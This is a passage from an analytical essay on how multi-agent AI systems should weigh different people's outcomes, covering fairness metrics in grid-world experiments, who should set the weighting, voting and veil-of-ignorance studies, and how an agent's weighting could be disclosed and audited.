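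*α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues, 2026) uses the family of functions that runs from the sum to maximin. A designer can switch between these functions by changing one parameter and keep the same learning algorithm, which makes comparisons cleaner. In Cleanup and Harvest, training on the fair objectives produced higher totals than training the corresponding algorithms on the plain sum. As with the earlier results for logarithms, this reflects how well the agents learned, not a flaw in the sum as a goal. The formula also adds a positive constant to every return. This moves the zero point and changes how strongly a given parameter value favours the worse-off.

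### Which metric reveals which failure

The results above suggest what to look for in each metric:

| Failure | Metrics that can miss it | Metrics that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A few agents do the unpaid work and get nothing | Total, median | Lowest return, share of the work |
| One agent receives almost everything | Total | Median, Gini coefficient, Nash welfare |
| Everyone is equally poor | Gini coefficient | Total, median, lowest return |
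| Rewards are fairly equal but the work isn't | Gini coefficient of rewards | Share of the work |
| The same agents pay in every episode | Total | Lowest return after averaging each agent over many episodes |
| Fines cancel out the harvest | Apples eaten, Nash welfare that counts losses as zero | Total including fines |
| One type of agent attacks another | Number of shots fired | Time each type spends out of the game |
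| Agents strip the patches early | Total | Average time at which they eat apples |
| A method occasionally collapses | Average over runs | The result of each run |

### What grid worlds can't show

Most of these experiments test agents with the partners they trained with. Mohamed and colleagues, for instance, measured performance during the last part of training, after the agents had adapted to one another over millions of steps. A deployed agent, however, often meets strangers and may deal with each only once.

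This matters because cooperation depends on what agents expect from each other. Economic models usually assume that each player knows exactly how altruistic the other is, an assumption that *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) calls "rarely defensible outside the laboratory".

Grid worlds also make outcomes easy to measure. Eating an apple has a known value, and no agent can misreport it. An assistant that schedules hospital appointments affects people's health, time and privacy, and its designer has to decide how to measure each. A function could do well in Cleanup and still harm patients because the designer left out something that matters to them.

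Most deployed language-model agents also don't learn a social preference from scratch, and their weighting can change with the wording of a prompt. A good result for inequity aversion in a small trained network is therefore weak evidence about a language model told to dislike inequality. Figures such as the 12% loss in total return shouldn't be applied to language models either, because they changed with the group's size and view even within Cleanup.

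The failures are more useful than the rankings because a designer can check for them in a setting closer to the intended use. A designer testing the scheduling assistant could replay a month of past requests under each candidate function, then add up each patient's waiting time and each nurse's late shifts. These totals would show whether the same people always lose, which the average wait would not.

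## Who should set the weighting

By replaying past requests, a hospital can learn that its scheduling assistant keeps sending the same patients to the back of the queue, but this doesn't settle who has the right to decide whether that is acceptable. The candidates are the developer that trained the model, the hospital that deploys it, moral experts, a legislature, and the patients and nurses whose time is at stake. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that, at present, a small number of people usually make the important design choices centrally.

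### Developers, deployers and users

The best argument for leaving the choice to the developer is practical. Nobody can train an agent without an objective, so the developer sets a weighting even if it would rather not. The developer is also most likely to notice, for example, that adding a constant to every return changes how much priority Nash welfare gives to the worst-off.

But nobody appointed the developer to decide how its agents should treat strangers, and it has a commercial interest in the decision. Bachmann and colleagues also warn that developers can easily use technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. Competition constrains the developer only if customers who dislike its weighting have real alternatives, and it does little for people who aren't customers, such as patients, who don't choose their hospital's scheduling software.

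Deployers and users have a different claim to set the weighting, because the agent works for them. They also know things about the setting that a developer doesn't, such as which farmers in an irrigation scheme hold which water rights. But their choice may harm other people. A hospital that wants to fill every appointment slot, for example, has little reason to give weight to a patient's long journey. Deployers and users could choose within limits, but someone else would have to set those limits.

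### Moral experts

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025), Steingrüber and Kevin Baum (not the Baum who wrote the article on standing) compare two ways of deciding what an AI system should be aligned with. One relies on moral theories or people with moral expertise, and the other on the people affected. Neither is tied to a training method. For example, either philosophers or the public could write the principles that a developer trains a model to follow.

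Experts are useful because the choice has consequences that most people wouldn't foresee. For example, an agent using maximin would take 8.9 units each from a million people to give one person 0.1. Experts' conclusions may also be close to the public's. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, citizens agreed with expert ethics in favouring procedures that maximise benefits, but had mixed views on which procedures are fair.

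The main objection to letting experts set the weighting is that they disagree, as Harsanyi and Rawls did. If we knew that one weighting was correct, its correctness would help justify imposing it on people who reject it. Steingrüber and Baum argue that we don't know which weighting is correct, and can't even be sure that a single correct one exists, so the experts' choice lacks that justification.

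The philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose handling this uncertainty by giving each moral theory a probability and choosing the option with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a panel divides its confidence equally between the sum and maximin. In the three-person example, A scores (21 + 1)/2 = 11, B scores (18 + 5)/2 = 11.5 and C scores (16.5 + 5.5)/2 = 11. The panel chooses B, even though the sum ranks A first and maximin ranks C first.

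However, the result depends on how the panel compares a point of total welfare with a point of the worst-off person's welfare. If it multiplies the maximin scores by ten, the averages become 15.5, 34 and 35.75, and C wins. Comparing theories' scales raises the same problem as comparing people's scales, and expertise in either theory doesn't solve it.

### A legislature

A legislature can bind every developer at once and act for people who never use the product, and voters can replace its members. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), the DeepMind researchers Weidinger and Gabriel say that experiments on people's moral choices can't by themselves determine the principles for AI, and that choosing those principles requires democratically legitimate processes.

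But an AI system can affect many people besides one country's voters. A model trained in one country may serve users in a hundred others, and children and future generations have no vote anywhere. Legislators also can't write a suitable number into law for every hospital, farm and road.

A statute could say who must count, forbid certain weightings, and leave the rest to a procedure that each sector must follow. This answers the objection about detail better than the one about foreigners, who would still depend on another country's parliament or on an international agreement.

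### The people affected

One argument for asking the people affected is that they know their own interests best. Another is the wisdom of crowds. If each of 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each has only a 40% chance. Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could vote too, and that the argument assumes there is a right answer, which is also in doubt.

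They consider an argument about coercion more promising. Suppose your AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of values you don't share. Whoever set those values is restricting what you can do, and giving you a say might make the restriction legitimate. To reach the conclusion that democratic routes are better than expert ones, a defender has to show four things:

- Designers can coerce people through an AI system's values.
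- Such coercion would be unjustified without a further argument.
- A democratic procedure would justify it.
- Experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties with all four. For instance, nobody is coercing you if you can easily use another assistant or walk to the shop. Regulators could therefore remove the threat of coercion by making sure several differently aligned systems are available, without holding a vote on any of them.

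That solution suits the shopper better than the people a social welfare function is supposed to protect. Being able to switch assistants makes the meat example harmless, but a patient can't switch when a hospital's assistant moves them to a later appointment. Some would hesitate to call this coercion, but the case for giving people a say is still stronger when an agent divides things among people who didn't choose it.

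Another worry is that people with very different values will agree on too little to guide an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that a combination of public and expert input may work best, at least in some settings. For example, the public could say which considerations matter, and experts could add any it missed.

Someone also has to decide how much say each group gets. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a study in which people chose between waiting, for example, eight weeks for an official to decide a welfare claim and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful rejection. About 20 percent of the American sample received benefits, in line with the population, while the British study aimed for half. If the participants had been voting on a real system, benefit recipients, who would bear the risk, would have had about a fifth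 of the votes in the US and about half in Britain.

### Giving people a say during development

Bachmann and colleagues argue that the public should have a say at many stages of development, including decisions about whether to build the system at all, what data to use, which objective and metrics to train on, and whether the result is good enough to deploy. They use social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, to match each stage to a type of voting problem. For example, choosing a short list of metrics resembles electing a committee.

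They suggest procedures based on the median for setting numerical thresholds, and these could also set a parameter such as g, the aversion to inequality. Suppose five people propose values of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 50. The average is 10.8, which is high enough to select C in the three-person example. The median is 1, which selects B, and it would still be 1 if the person who proposed 50 had proposed 5,000.

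Bachmann and colleagues also propose testing the finished system as if it were a voting rule. An auditor gives the system requests along with each group's stated preferences, then counts how often it breaks certain conditions. One condition is Pareto efficiency. Another is that no group should end up worse off because it stated its preferences. The paper's formula reverses this comparison, so an auditor should follow the written description instead. Testing only for anonymity, which means treating everyone's input alike, is not enough because a system that ignores all input would pass.

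They leave open who the stakeholders are, but say that some groups may deserve more weight at some stages and that people should set those weights democratically too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers. Someone would then have to decide how to choose the council and how its members should vote.

### The regress

This problem appears even in the three-person example. Suppose the three people vote on which function an agent should use, knowing that the sum will lead to A, Nash welfare to B and maximin to C. If they care only about their own outcomes, the first two rank the functions in that order and the third ranks them in reverse. Different procedures then give different results:

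| Procedure | Function selected |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The sum |
| Pick the function that is nobody's last choice | Nash welfare |
| Keep maximin unless everyone agrees to change it | Maximin |

The group therefore has to agree on a procedure first, and a vote on procedures would need its own procedure. By Arrow's theorem, no procedure based only on rankings meets all of his conditions.

Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. Even the idea that votes should be free and equal is a moral assumption that someone affected might reasonably reject. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes a system in which ethical principles act as the voters and rank a model's possible answers. It notes that the principles could come from an earlier vote among people, which moves the problem to that vote.

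Experts face the regress too, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. Someone has to choose the experts, and they need a way to combine their views. A developer can end the regress by simply deciding, but that doesn't justify the decision.

A group has several more reasonable places to stop. It can first check whether all the procedures pick the same function, which would leave nothing to settle. It can also stop at a level where people mostly agree. For example, someone who rejects maximin may still accept one person, one vote. Or it can start from an institution that most people already accept, such as a parliament, and allow later revisions.

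Winning a vote held under its own rules is too easy a test for a procedure that sets the weighting. A rule that requires unanimity for any change, for example, will survive as long as one person wants to keep it, even if everyone else objects.

The remaining options are to ask people only what they could not accept, or to ask them to choose before they know which position they will be in.

### Ruling options out

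Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, study what they call collective consent. Instead of picking the best option, a group decides which options are defensible and leaves the final choice for later. Each person evaluates the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. There are three reasons to block an option:

- Too few people accept it.
- It comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority with shared objections.
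- A clearly better option exists, such as one that everyone accepts.

A simple majority threshold deals with the first reason but gives minorities no power. The researchers therefore propose a rule under which a group of people who all reject an option can block it if

(size of the group)/(number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of the options that everyone in the group prefers to it).

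Suppose everyone in the three-person example accepts any situation that gives them at least 5. Only the third person rejects A. The left side is 1/2, because two people accept A, and the right side is 1/3, because the third person prefers two of the three options. The third person can therefore block A, which would have passed a majority vote. B and C both pass, so someone still has to choose between them.

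Larger minorities can block more options. Among 100 people, a united group of 20 can block up to about a quarter of the options, whatever the other 80 want. To pass, an option needs to be accepted by at least half of the people.

Dong and colleagues tested several rules on five datasets. In one, people ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 cases, a majority threshold let through an answer that failed the test of minority protection. A simpler veto rule protected minorities, but in 52 cases it let through an answer that fewer than half of the people accepted. The proposed rule avoided both failures in all five datasets, as its mathematical guarantees imply, but it needs an extra filter for the third reason for blocking.

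The analysis assumes that people report their views honestly, but someone who calls every option except their favourite unacceptable may gain blocking power. The outcome also depends on which options the designer includes. If the designer adds two more options that are exactly as bad for the third person as A, and the other two people accept them, the third person prefers only two of the five options to A. The right side of the formula rises to 3/5, and the veto fails. The extra filter would still remove A here, because everyone accepts B and C, but there won't always be an option that everyone accepts.

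Under collective consent, somebody still has to choose the blocking rule and write the menu, so the regress continues. But collective consent requires less agreement, because people who would never agree on the best value of g may still agree that a situation that leaves someone destitute is unacceptable.

### Choosing without knowing one's position

*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies, with 2,508 people, that tested a version of Rawls's thought experiment. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different quality, with an AI assistant. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants thought they were human. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or maximize the total harvest by helping those with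 the best fields. Some knew which field they had when they chose, while others chose behind the veil, without knowing their field.

Gabriel and McKee (2023), in *How can we build human values into AI?*, report that almost 75% of people behind the veil chose to help the worst-off, compared with almost 25% of those who knew their position. (They also describe the gap as about twofold, so the second figure is only approximate.) The scientific paper gives odds ratios. The odds are 3 to 1 for a share of 75% and 1 to 3 for a share of 25%, which makes a ratio of 9, close to the figure for the first study:

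| Study | Participants | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| Larger repeat | 890 | 2.6 |
| Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| Participants knew the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | 235 | no reliable effect |

The two largest studies found much smaller effects than the first, so the gap of 75% to 25% probably overstates how much the veil matters.

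The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked whether they would make the same choice again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those behind the veil repeated that choice even though it would now cost them money, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest, the figures were 29% behind the veil and 33% for those who had known their position, so the veil didn't make them more likely to repeat that choice. Overall, in the first three studies, people behind the veil were more likely to repeat a choice that would now cost them money. This is some evidence that the veil leads people to choices they still accept once they learn their position, though the effect wasn't reliable in the fourth and fifth studies.

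Whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice predicted that choice much better than their attitude to risk did. This supports Rawls's claim that maximin doesn't depend on unusual caution. However, people gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been rationalising.

In the last study, participants still saw charts of what each principle would do, but without the written descriptions, the veil no longer had a reliable effect. Whoever writes the descriptions may therefore influence the result, which is a weakness in the method.

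The participants also lived in the United Kingdom, played for small sums, and had only two principles to choose from. Neither was the obvious compromise of guaranteeing everyone a minimum and then maximising the total. People supported such compromises in older experiments by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, where groups of five students ranked several principles, earned money under them, and then talked until they all agreed on one. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) uses that design for a replication with AI agents. This can show which principles the agents settle on, but their agreement can't replace the consent of the people affected.

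In *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, a survey of earlier research, Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021) found that people choose differently behind a veil of ignorance than when they act as an impartial planner for others. A designer who uses the veil is therefore choosing one kind of impartiality over another, which can change the weighting. The survey also found that many people reject the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement, and that they care a lot about where the difference in income came from.

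### Training an agent to win votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) let people vote on results instead of principles. Groups of four played an investment game. In each round, one player received 10 coins and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60% before a "referee" divided it among them.

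The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then trained an AI referee by reinforcement learning to win the votes of these simulated players, tested it on real people, and used the new data to improve the simulation.

Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the other three have 2 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins. The table shows how three standard rules would divide it, and how the AI referee did in votes against them and two other rivals:

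| Rival | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets | Votes for the AI referee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the share of one's own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |
| AI referee trained on simulated self-interested players | – | – | 57.2% |
| Human referees paid to win votes | – | – | 63.3% |

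The AI referee mostly followed the third rule, which rewards players for how much they give relative to what they have. But it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins. It lost its lead over the third rule when starting amounts were most unequal, getting 47.4% of the votes.

The vote-seeking referee trained on self-interested players took from the rich player and gave to the other three. The rich player soon stopped contributing, and everyone lost, including the poorer players. In this game, the minority was protected because the majority needed its contributions. Patients with a rare disease have no such leverage over other patients, so a scheduling assistant trained to win votes could neglect them.

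Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority, and suggest changing the training objective to prevent this, much as laws protect minorities. Their experiment also used a milder alternative to majority rule, in which a group's chance of playing again under each referee equalled that referee's share of the group's four votes. A single dissenter therefore still had a one-in-four chance of getting their choice. Under the researchers' proposal, an AI system would design policies but not govern, and elected representatives would decide whether to carry them out.

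Later work has made the method depend less on the researchers' own ideas. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that starts with a random way of dividing the fund. People play under two variants and vote, the system learns from the result, and the process repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

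They also identify remaining problems. People who know that their behaviour will train the system may act strategically to influence it, and voting leaves out deliberation. Researchers still decide whom to sample and how to combine the votes, so the regress arises here too.

### What users could adjust

Users have the best claim to adjust the parts of the weighting that affect only themselves or people who have agreed. A user can reasonably tell an assistant to be more generous with the user's money, or to ask more questions before acting. A family dividing its holiday budget could choose any value of g that all its members accept.

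The weight on outsiders is different, because each user has a reason to lower it. Suppose two users' agents play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both agents give the other user's payoff a weight above 2/3, they cooperate and each user gets 3. If only one user resets their agent's weight to zero, that user gets 5, but if both do this, each gets 1. The users then face the same dilemma as their agents, and both would be better off with a minimum weight that neither can change.

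That minimum should apply to each outsider separately, not to their average outcome, as the earlier example of the 1,000 customers showed. Users also shouldn't be able to remove people from the list, change the units or zero point for others' outcomes, or set a negative weight, since any of these would let them get around the minimum.

A weighting that users can't change can still be revised over time. Weidinger and Gabriel told Nautilus that people's views on AI are likely to change, so someone will need to ask them repeatedly. For the hospital's assistant, a law could require that every patient counts, and a council of patients and staff could set the longest acceptable wait and review it each year. The hospital could then adjust how the assistant fills the remaining appointments.

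## Showing people what weighting an agent uses

A council of patients and staff can review an agent's weighting only if it can find out what the weighting is. Suppose a hospital's policy promises that its scheduling agent treats all departments fairly. The developer trained the agent to maximize the total number of appointments. In use, the agent mostly favours whichever department sends its requests first. Someone who asks about the weighting could get an accurate description of the policy, the training objective or the agent's behaviour, and each would describe a different weighting.

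The stated weighting is the one given in the policy, and it can also appear in a prompt or a published document. The trained weighting is the objective the developer used in training. The revealed weighting is the function that best fits the agent's choices.

### How the three come apart

A statement of an agent's weighting can be too vague to identify one objective. For example, "fairly" could describe maximin, Nash welfare or a penalty for inequality. A statement can also be wrong, as in GTAlign, whose prompt described a sum while the reward used a product, or it can be incomplete. Anthropic describes Claude's constitution as crucial to training, but says it may use some narrower guidelines mainly in training and not publish them widely. It expects most of these to be mundane and wants all of them to be consistent with the constitution.

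Training may also fail to produce the behaviour that the objective rewards. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and promises to report discrepancies in places such as the system cards it publishes for its models. OpenAI's Model Spec is its public description of how its models should behave. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI said when it updated the spec that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

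The people affected by an agent's decisions can't easily tell how it weights their interests. A patient whose appointment moves three times can't tell whether the agent gives them little weight or the scanner keeps breaking down. Someone has to pool many people's records to estimate the revealed weighting.

### Checking each against the others

An auditor with access to the training records can check directly whether an agent was trained with its stated weighting. The auditor takes a few recorded episodes, applies the stated formula to everyone's outcomes, and compares the result with the reward the agent received. If the outcomes were 10, 10 and 1, a reward of 21 indicates that the agent was trained on their sum, while a reward of 100 indicates their product. A hospital that buys its software can ask for this access in the contract.

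Checking behaviour doesn't require access to the code. The auditor offers the agent choices on which the functions disagree. The four choices below separate the sum, a floor of 4 followed by the sum, Nash welfare, rank weights of 3, 2 and 1, and maximin:

| Option with the larger total | More equal option | Functions that pick the more equal option |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 1 | 7, 6, 5 | All except the sum |
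| 12, 5, 4 | 7, 7, 6 | Nash welfare, rank weights, maximin |
| 15, 15, 6 | 12, 11, 10 | Rank weights, maximin |
| 7, 6, 5 | 5.5, 5.5, 5.5 | Maximin |

Across the four choices, an agent that uses the sum never picks the more equal option. An agent that uses the floor picks it once, one that uses Nash welfare twice, one that uses the rank weights three times, and one that uses maximin all four times. These choices can't rule out every other function, though. For example, an agent with inequality aversion g = 2 would give the same answers as one that uses the rank weights.

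The auditor should then swap the departments' outcomes and ask again, to detect favouritism. If the agent is a language model, the auditor should also ask each question in several wordings, since its answers can change with details that shouldn't matter. It helps to include some options that are worse for everyone. An agent that picks one is probably making mistakes, and no sensible weighting will explain its choices.

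### A sample disclosure

Most people affected by an agent won't read its code or run an audit, but they could read one page. Here is such a page for an agent that divides a hospital scanner's time among three departments. All the details and results are invented.

| Scanner scheduling agent | |
|---|---|
| **Who counts** | Patients of cardiology, oncology and neurology. Each department counts equally, whatever its size. A separate limit on late shifts protects staff. The hospital's income and the software company's interests have no weight. |
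| **Measure** | The number of scans a day that each department gets within its target waiting time, averaged over four weeks. The figures come from the booking system. |
| **Units and zero point** | One scan counts as one unit in every department. Zero means no scans within the target time. |
| **Function** | Nash welfare (g = 1). The agent multiplies the three departments' figures and picks the schedule with the highest result. |
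| **Example** | Schedule A gives the departments 10, 10 and 1 scans, B gives them 7, 6 and 5, and C gives them 5.5 each. The agent picks B. It would pick A if g were below about 0.5, and C if g were above about 10. |
| **Results for the worst-off** | In a replay of 12 weeks of requests, the department with the fewest scans averaged 4.6 a day. It averaged 3.1 under the old manual schedule and would have averaged 1.4 under the largest total. Neurology came last in 9 of the 12 weeks. |
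| **Cost** | The total was 17.7 scans a day, compared with a possible 20.2. |
| **Does it follow the formula?** | In 188 of 200 test choices. Nine of the 12 errors cost neurology scans. |
| **Who set it** | A council of patients and staff chose the function and reviews it every year. The software company chose the training method. |
| **How to contest it** | Patients and staff can ask why the agent chose a schedule and get an answer within ten working days. A reviewer outside the scheduling team can rebook a scan. Ten complaints about the same problem trigger a council review. |

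The page gives people something specific to object to. If neurology has four times as many patients as cardiology and the agent counts departments equally, neurology patients will probably wait longer. A neurologist could also point out that the agent's errors mostly hurt one department, which the 94% success rate doesn't show.

The agent's choice here also depends on the zero point. If the hospital also counted five scans a day that each department does on its own equipment, the agent would switch to A, as in the earlier example with 5 added to every outcome. Few readers would work this out from the words "Nash welfare", so the hospital should say on the page if a reasonable change to the measure would change the agent's choice in the example.

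### What leading developers publish

The large developers' documents are much longer than this and contain much less about weighting. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is 84 pages long, according to Mor, Abend and colleagues in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. It is written mainly for Claude.

Claude's constitution distinguishes principals, on whose behalf Claude acts, from others whose interests Claude should consider, such as third parties in a conversation. If the interests of principals and others conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to act like a contractor who builds what clients want without violating the safety codes that protect other people. Claude should consider how likely, severe and widespread a harm is, whether those affected consented, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude would cause the harm directly.

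Anthropic doesn't attach numbers to these factors. Considering how widespread a harm is suggests adding up losses, while considering vulnerability suggests some priority for the worse-off. The constitution also has a few absolute prohibitions, which rule out options much as a floor does. But a reader still couldn't tell whether Claude would choose A or B for the scanner. The constitution includes legal and reputational harm to Anthropic among the harms Claude should weigh, although Claude is not supposed to privilege the company's interests when deciding how to help users. A one-page disclosure would have to include the weight given to this harm.

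Anthropic's preference for judgement over strict rules explains much of this. Anthropic accepts that judgement is less predictable, less transparent and harder to evaluate, but argues that rules often fail in situations the people who wrote them didn't foresee. That argument is reasonable for a general assistant that handles millions of different requests, but weaker for an agent that makes the same kind of allocation every day, because its designers can foresee most of the situations.

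OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes care as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This arrangement determines whose instructions the model follows, but not how much each person's outcome counts. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as a goal, but doesn't specify how to weigh harm to users against harm to others.

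Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, points out that users can now explicitly override the Spec's instruction to control and communicate side effects. This change could matter to people outside the conversation, since side effects often fall on them. However, the Spec's red lines are unchanged, and Mowshowitz reports Claude Opus's view that users could already override the instruction in practice.

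Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the Spec requires in hard cases. Examples could reveal a weighting even in a document without numbers. OpenAI could describe a request that saves a user an hour but takes ten minutes of a stranger's time, say what the model should do, and then increase the time the stranger loses until the answer changes.

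Publishing a document of this kind doesn't necessarily bind the company legally. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes Claude's constitution as an alignment tool in practice, not a source of legal liability.

Some European laws come close to requiring disclosure of a weighting. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms state the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some matter more than others, but it doesn't cover the scheduling of a hospital's scanner. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to record what a system is designed to optimise for, but in technical documentation meant for regulators. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A patient whose scan keeps being rescheduled might qualify. None of these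 laws specifically requires the hospital to publish whose outcomes count, how they are measured, and which social welfare function combines them.

### Readable rules for groups of agents

A developer can give the same written rules to all the language-model agents working together on a task. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* tests different rules in a small simulated world. Six agents in two teams gather materials for two building projects. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so at most two remain after 40 turns.

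The researchers had a language model repeatedly revise the rules, keeping versions that scored well on

0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × share of agents surviving − 0.2 × conflict.

They compared the result with two other sets of rules, over ten runs each:

| Rules | Score | Project completion | Agents surviving | Productive actions | Social actions, such as messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 33% | 25% | 62% |
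| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.332 | 51% | 33% | 37% | 55% |
| Evolved | **0.556** | **91%** | 33% | **84%** | 1% |

The evolved set has seven rules in order of priority. The first is to deposit needed materials immediately, and the last is to avoid aggression unless attacked. The researchers argue that specific, ranked rules let agents predict one another, so they don't need to talk much. Agents told to be helpful often spent their turns announcing where they were. The researchers attribute this partly to the three general rules being unranked, although their appendix gives those rules priorities from 1 to 3.

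Specific rules help human readers for the same reason. A reader can tell what an agent will do from "deposit immediately" but not from "be helpful". But nobody could work out from the seven rules that they were selected using weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

The description of the score is also misleading. The researchers present the survival term as Rawlsian concern for the worst-off, but the game eliminates four of the six agents however well they behave. The term therefore added 0.1 to all three scores, and the evolved rules won almost entirely on productivity. Survival differed only under a fourth, deliberately hostile set of rules, which left no survivors. A developer who publishes readable rules should also publish the score used to select them and how much each term affected the result.

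### How people judge an agent they play with

People form a view of an agent's weighting even if nobody tells them what it is. McKee and colleagues recruited 501 people for three studies to test this with the Coins agents described earlier. In Coins, a player who takes the other player's coin gains less than the other player loses. The agents had an SVO angle of either 0° or 45°, and the researchers made half of them clumsy by giving each of their actions a 0.5 probability of being replaced.

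In the first two studies, 200 people each played 12 one-minute games, meeting every agent several times. They rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent each agent seemed, and said which they preferred. They saw the 45° agents as much warmer than the selfish ones and preferred them. Their ratings predicted their preferences better than their scores in the game did.

People liked an agent less if it seemed more competent, and they preferred the clumsy selfish agent to the skilful one. A skilful selfish agent is better at taking people's coins, but this may be only part of the reason, because perceived competence still predicted preferences after the researchers accounted for people's scores.

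The third study replaced stated preferences with a real choice. Each of 301 people played one game with one agent, then decided whether to play the next game with it or alone. Each additional unit of perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds of staying with the agent, while perceived competence made no significant difference.

So people can detect a large difference in how much an agent cares about them within a minute, and that difference affects whether they want to deal with the agent again. However, the study compared only two angles, with a single other player. It doesn't show that people could distinguish 45° from 60°, and in a two-player game they can't see how an agent divides things among others. For example, a patient might find a scheduling agent warm because it gives that patient early appointments by making someone else wait longer.

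### When machines say what they are

Disclosure can also make people less cooperative. *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. About half played with another person and half with a bot that learned as it played. The researchers told about half of each group the truth about their partner and misled the rest.

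People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, but believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which cancelled the bots' advantage. This drop wasn't significant in the first round. It appeared in the second, whether or not the partner had cooperated, and persisted as people gained experience.

The researchers then told another 190 people that they would probably do better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference. The bots also adapted to how players treated them. When players knew they were playing with a bot, the bot came to expect lower payoffs, which made it less likely to try for mutual cooperation.

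These players were told whether their partner was a human or a bot, but not what it valued. People who learn that an agent gives substantial weight to their welfare might trust it more or take advantage of it. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues left the effect of describing a bot's prosocial tendencies to future research.

They suggest that people might accept some concealment in return for better cooperation, but a bot can't ask for permission to pass as human without giving itself away. Society would therefore need a general policy. The data ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know in most situations, or at least wherever the interaction could harm them. A hospital can avoid this difficulty with weightings by asking patients in advance how much they want to know. Secrecy is also harder to justify in this case, since patients can't contest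 a weighting they don't know about.

### Can people game a published weighting?

The main objection to publishing a weighting is that people will use it to get more than their share. In the scanner example, cardiology gets 10 scans under A and 7 under B. Doubling its reported figures wouldn't help, because the product ranks schedules the same way in any units. But if cardiology under-reports every figure by six scans a day, A becomes 4, 10 and 1, with a product of 40, while B becomes 1, 6 and 5, with a product of 30. C drops out because cardiology's figure falls below zero. The agent then picks A, which leaves neurology with one scan.

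That is a good reason to take the figures from the booking system, as the sample page does, but it doesn't justify secrecy. A department that deals with the agent every day can learn by trial and error which reports get it more scans. The Coins players formed an impression of their partner in a minute, without any documentation. Secrecy would mostly hide the weighting from patients, who see too few decisions to work it out.

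People may also exploit an agent that they know is generous. Some of the Coins players did this without being told anything about the agent. One wrote, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and added that they felt bad about it. McKee and colleagues note that such guilt conflicts with other research, which found people keen to exploit benevolent AI. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on guilt to stop its departments from exploiting an agent.

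How much a published weighting helps an exploiter depends on the weighting. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a selfish person who reads that an agent always cooperates will defect and get 5 each round. If the agent instead cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, always defecting for three rounds earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, while always cooperating earns 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. Publishing this rule gives even selfish people a reason to cooperate.

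Firm rules can also make an agent harder to manipulate. Anthropic counts this among the advantages of rules, and thinks rules make most sense where a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. A department can argue with an agent that uses its judgement, perhaps by calling every request urgent, but it has less to argue about if the agent multiplies three numbers from the booking system.

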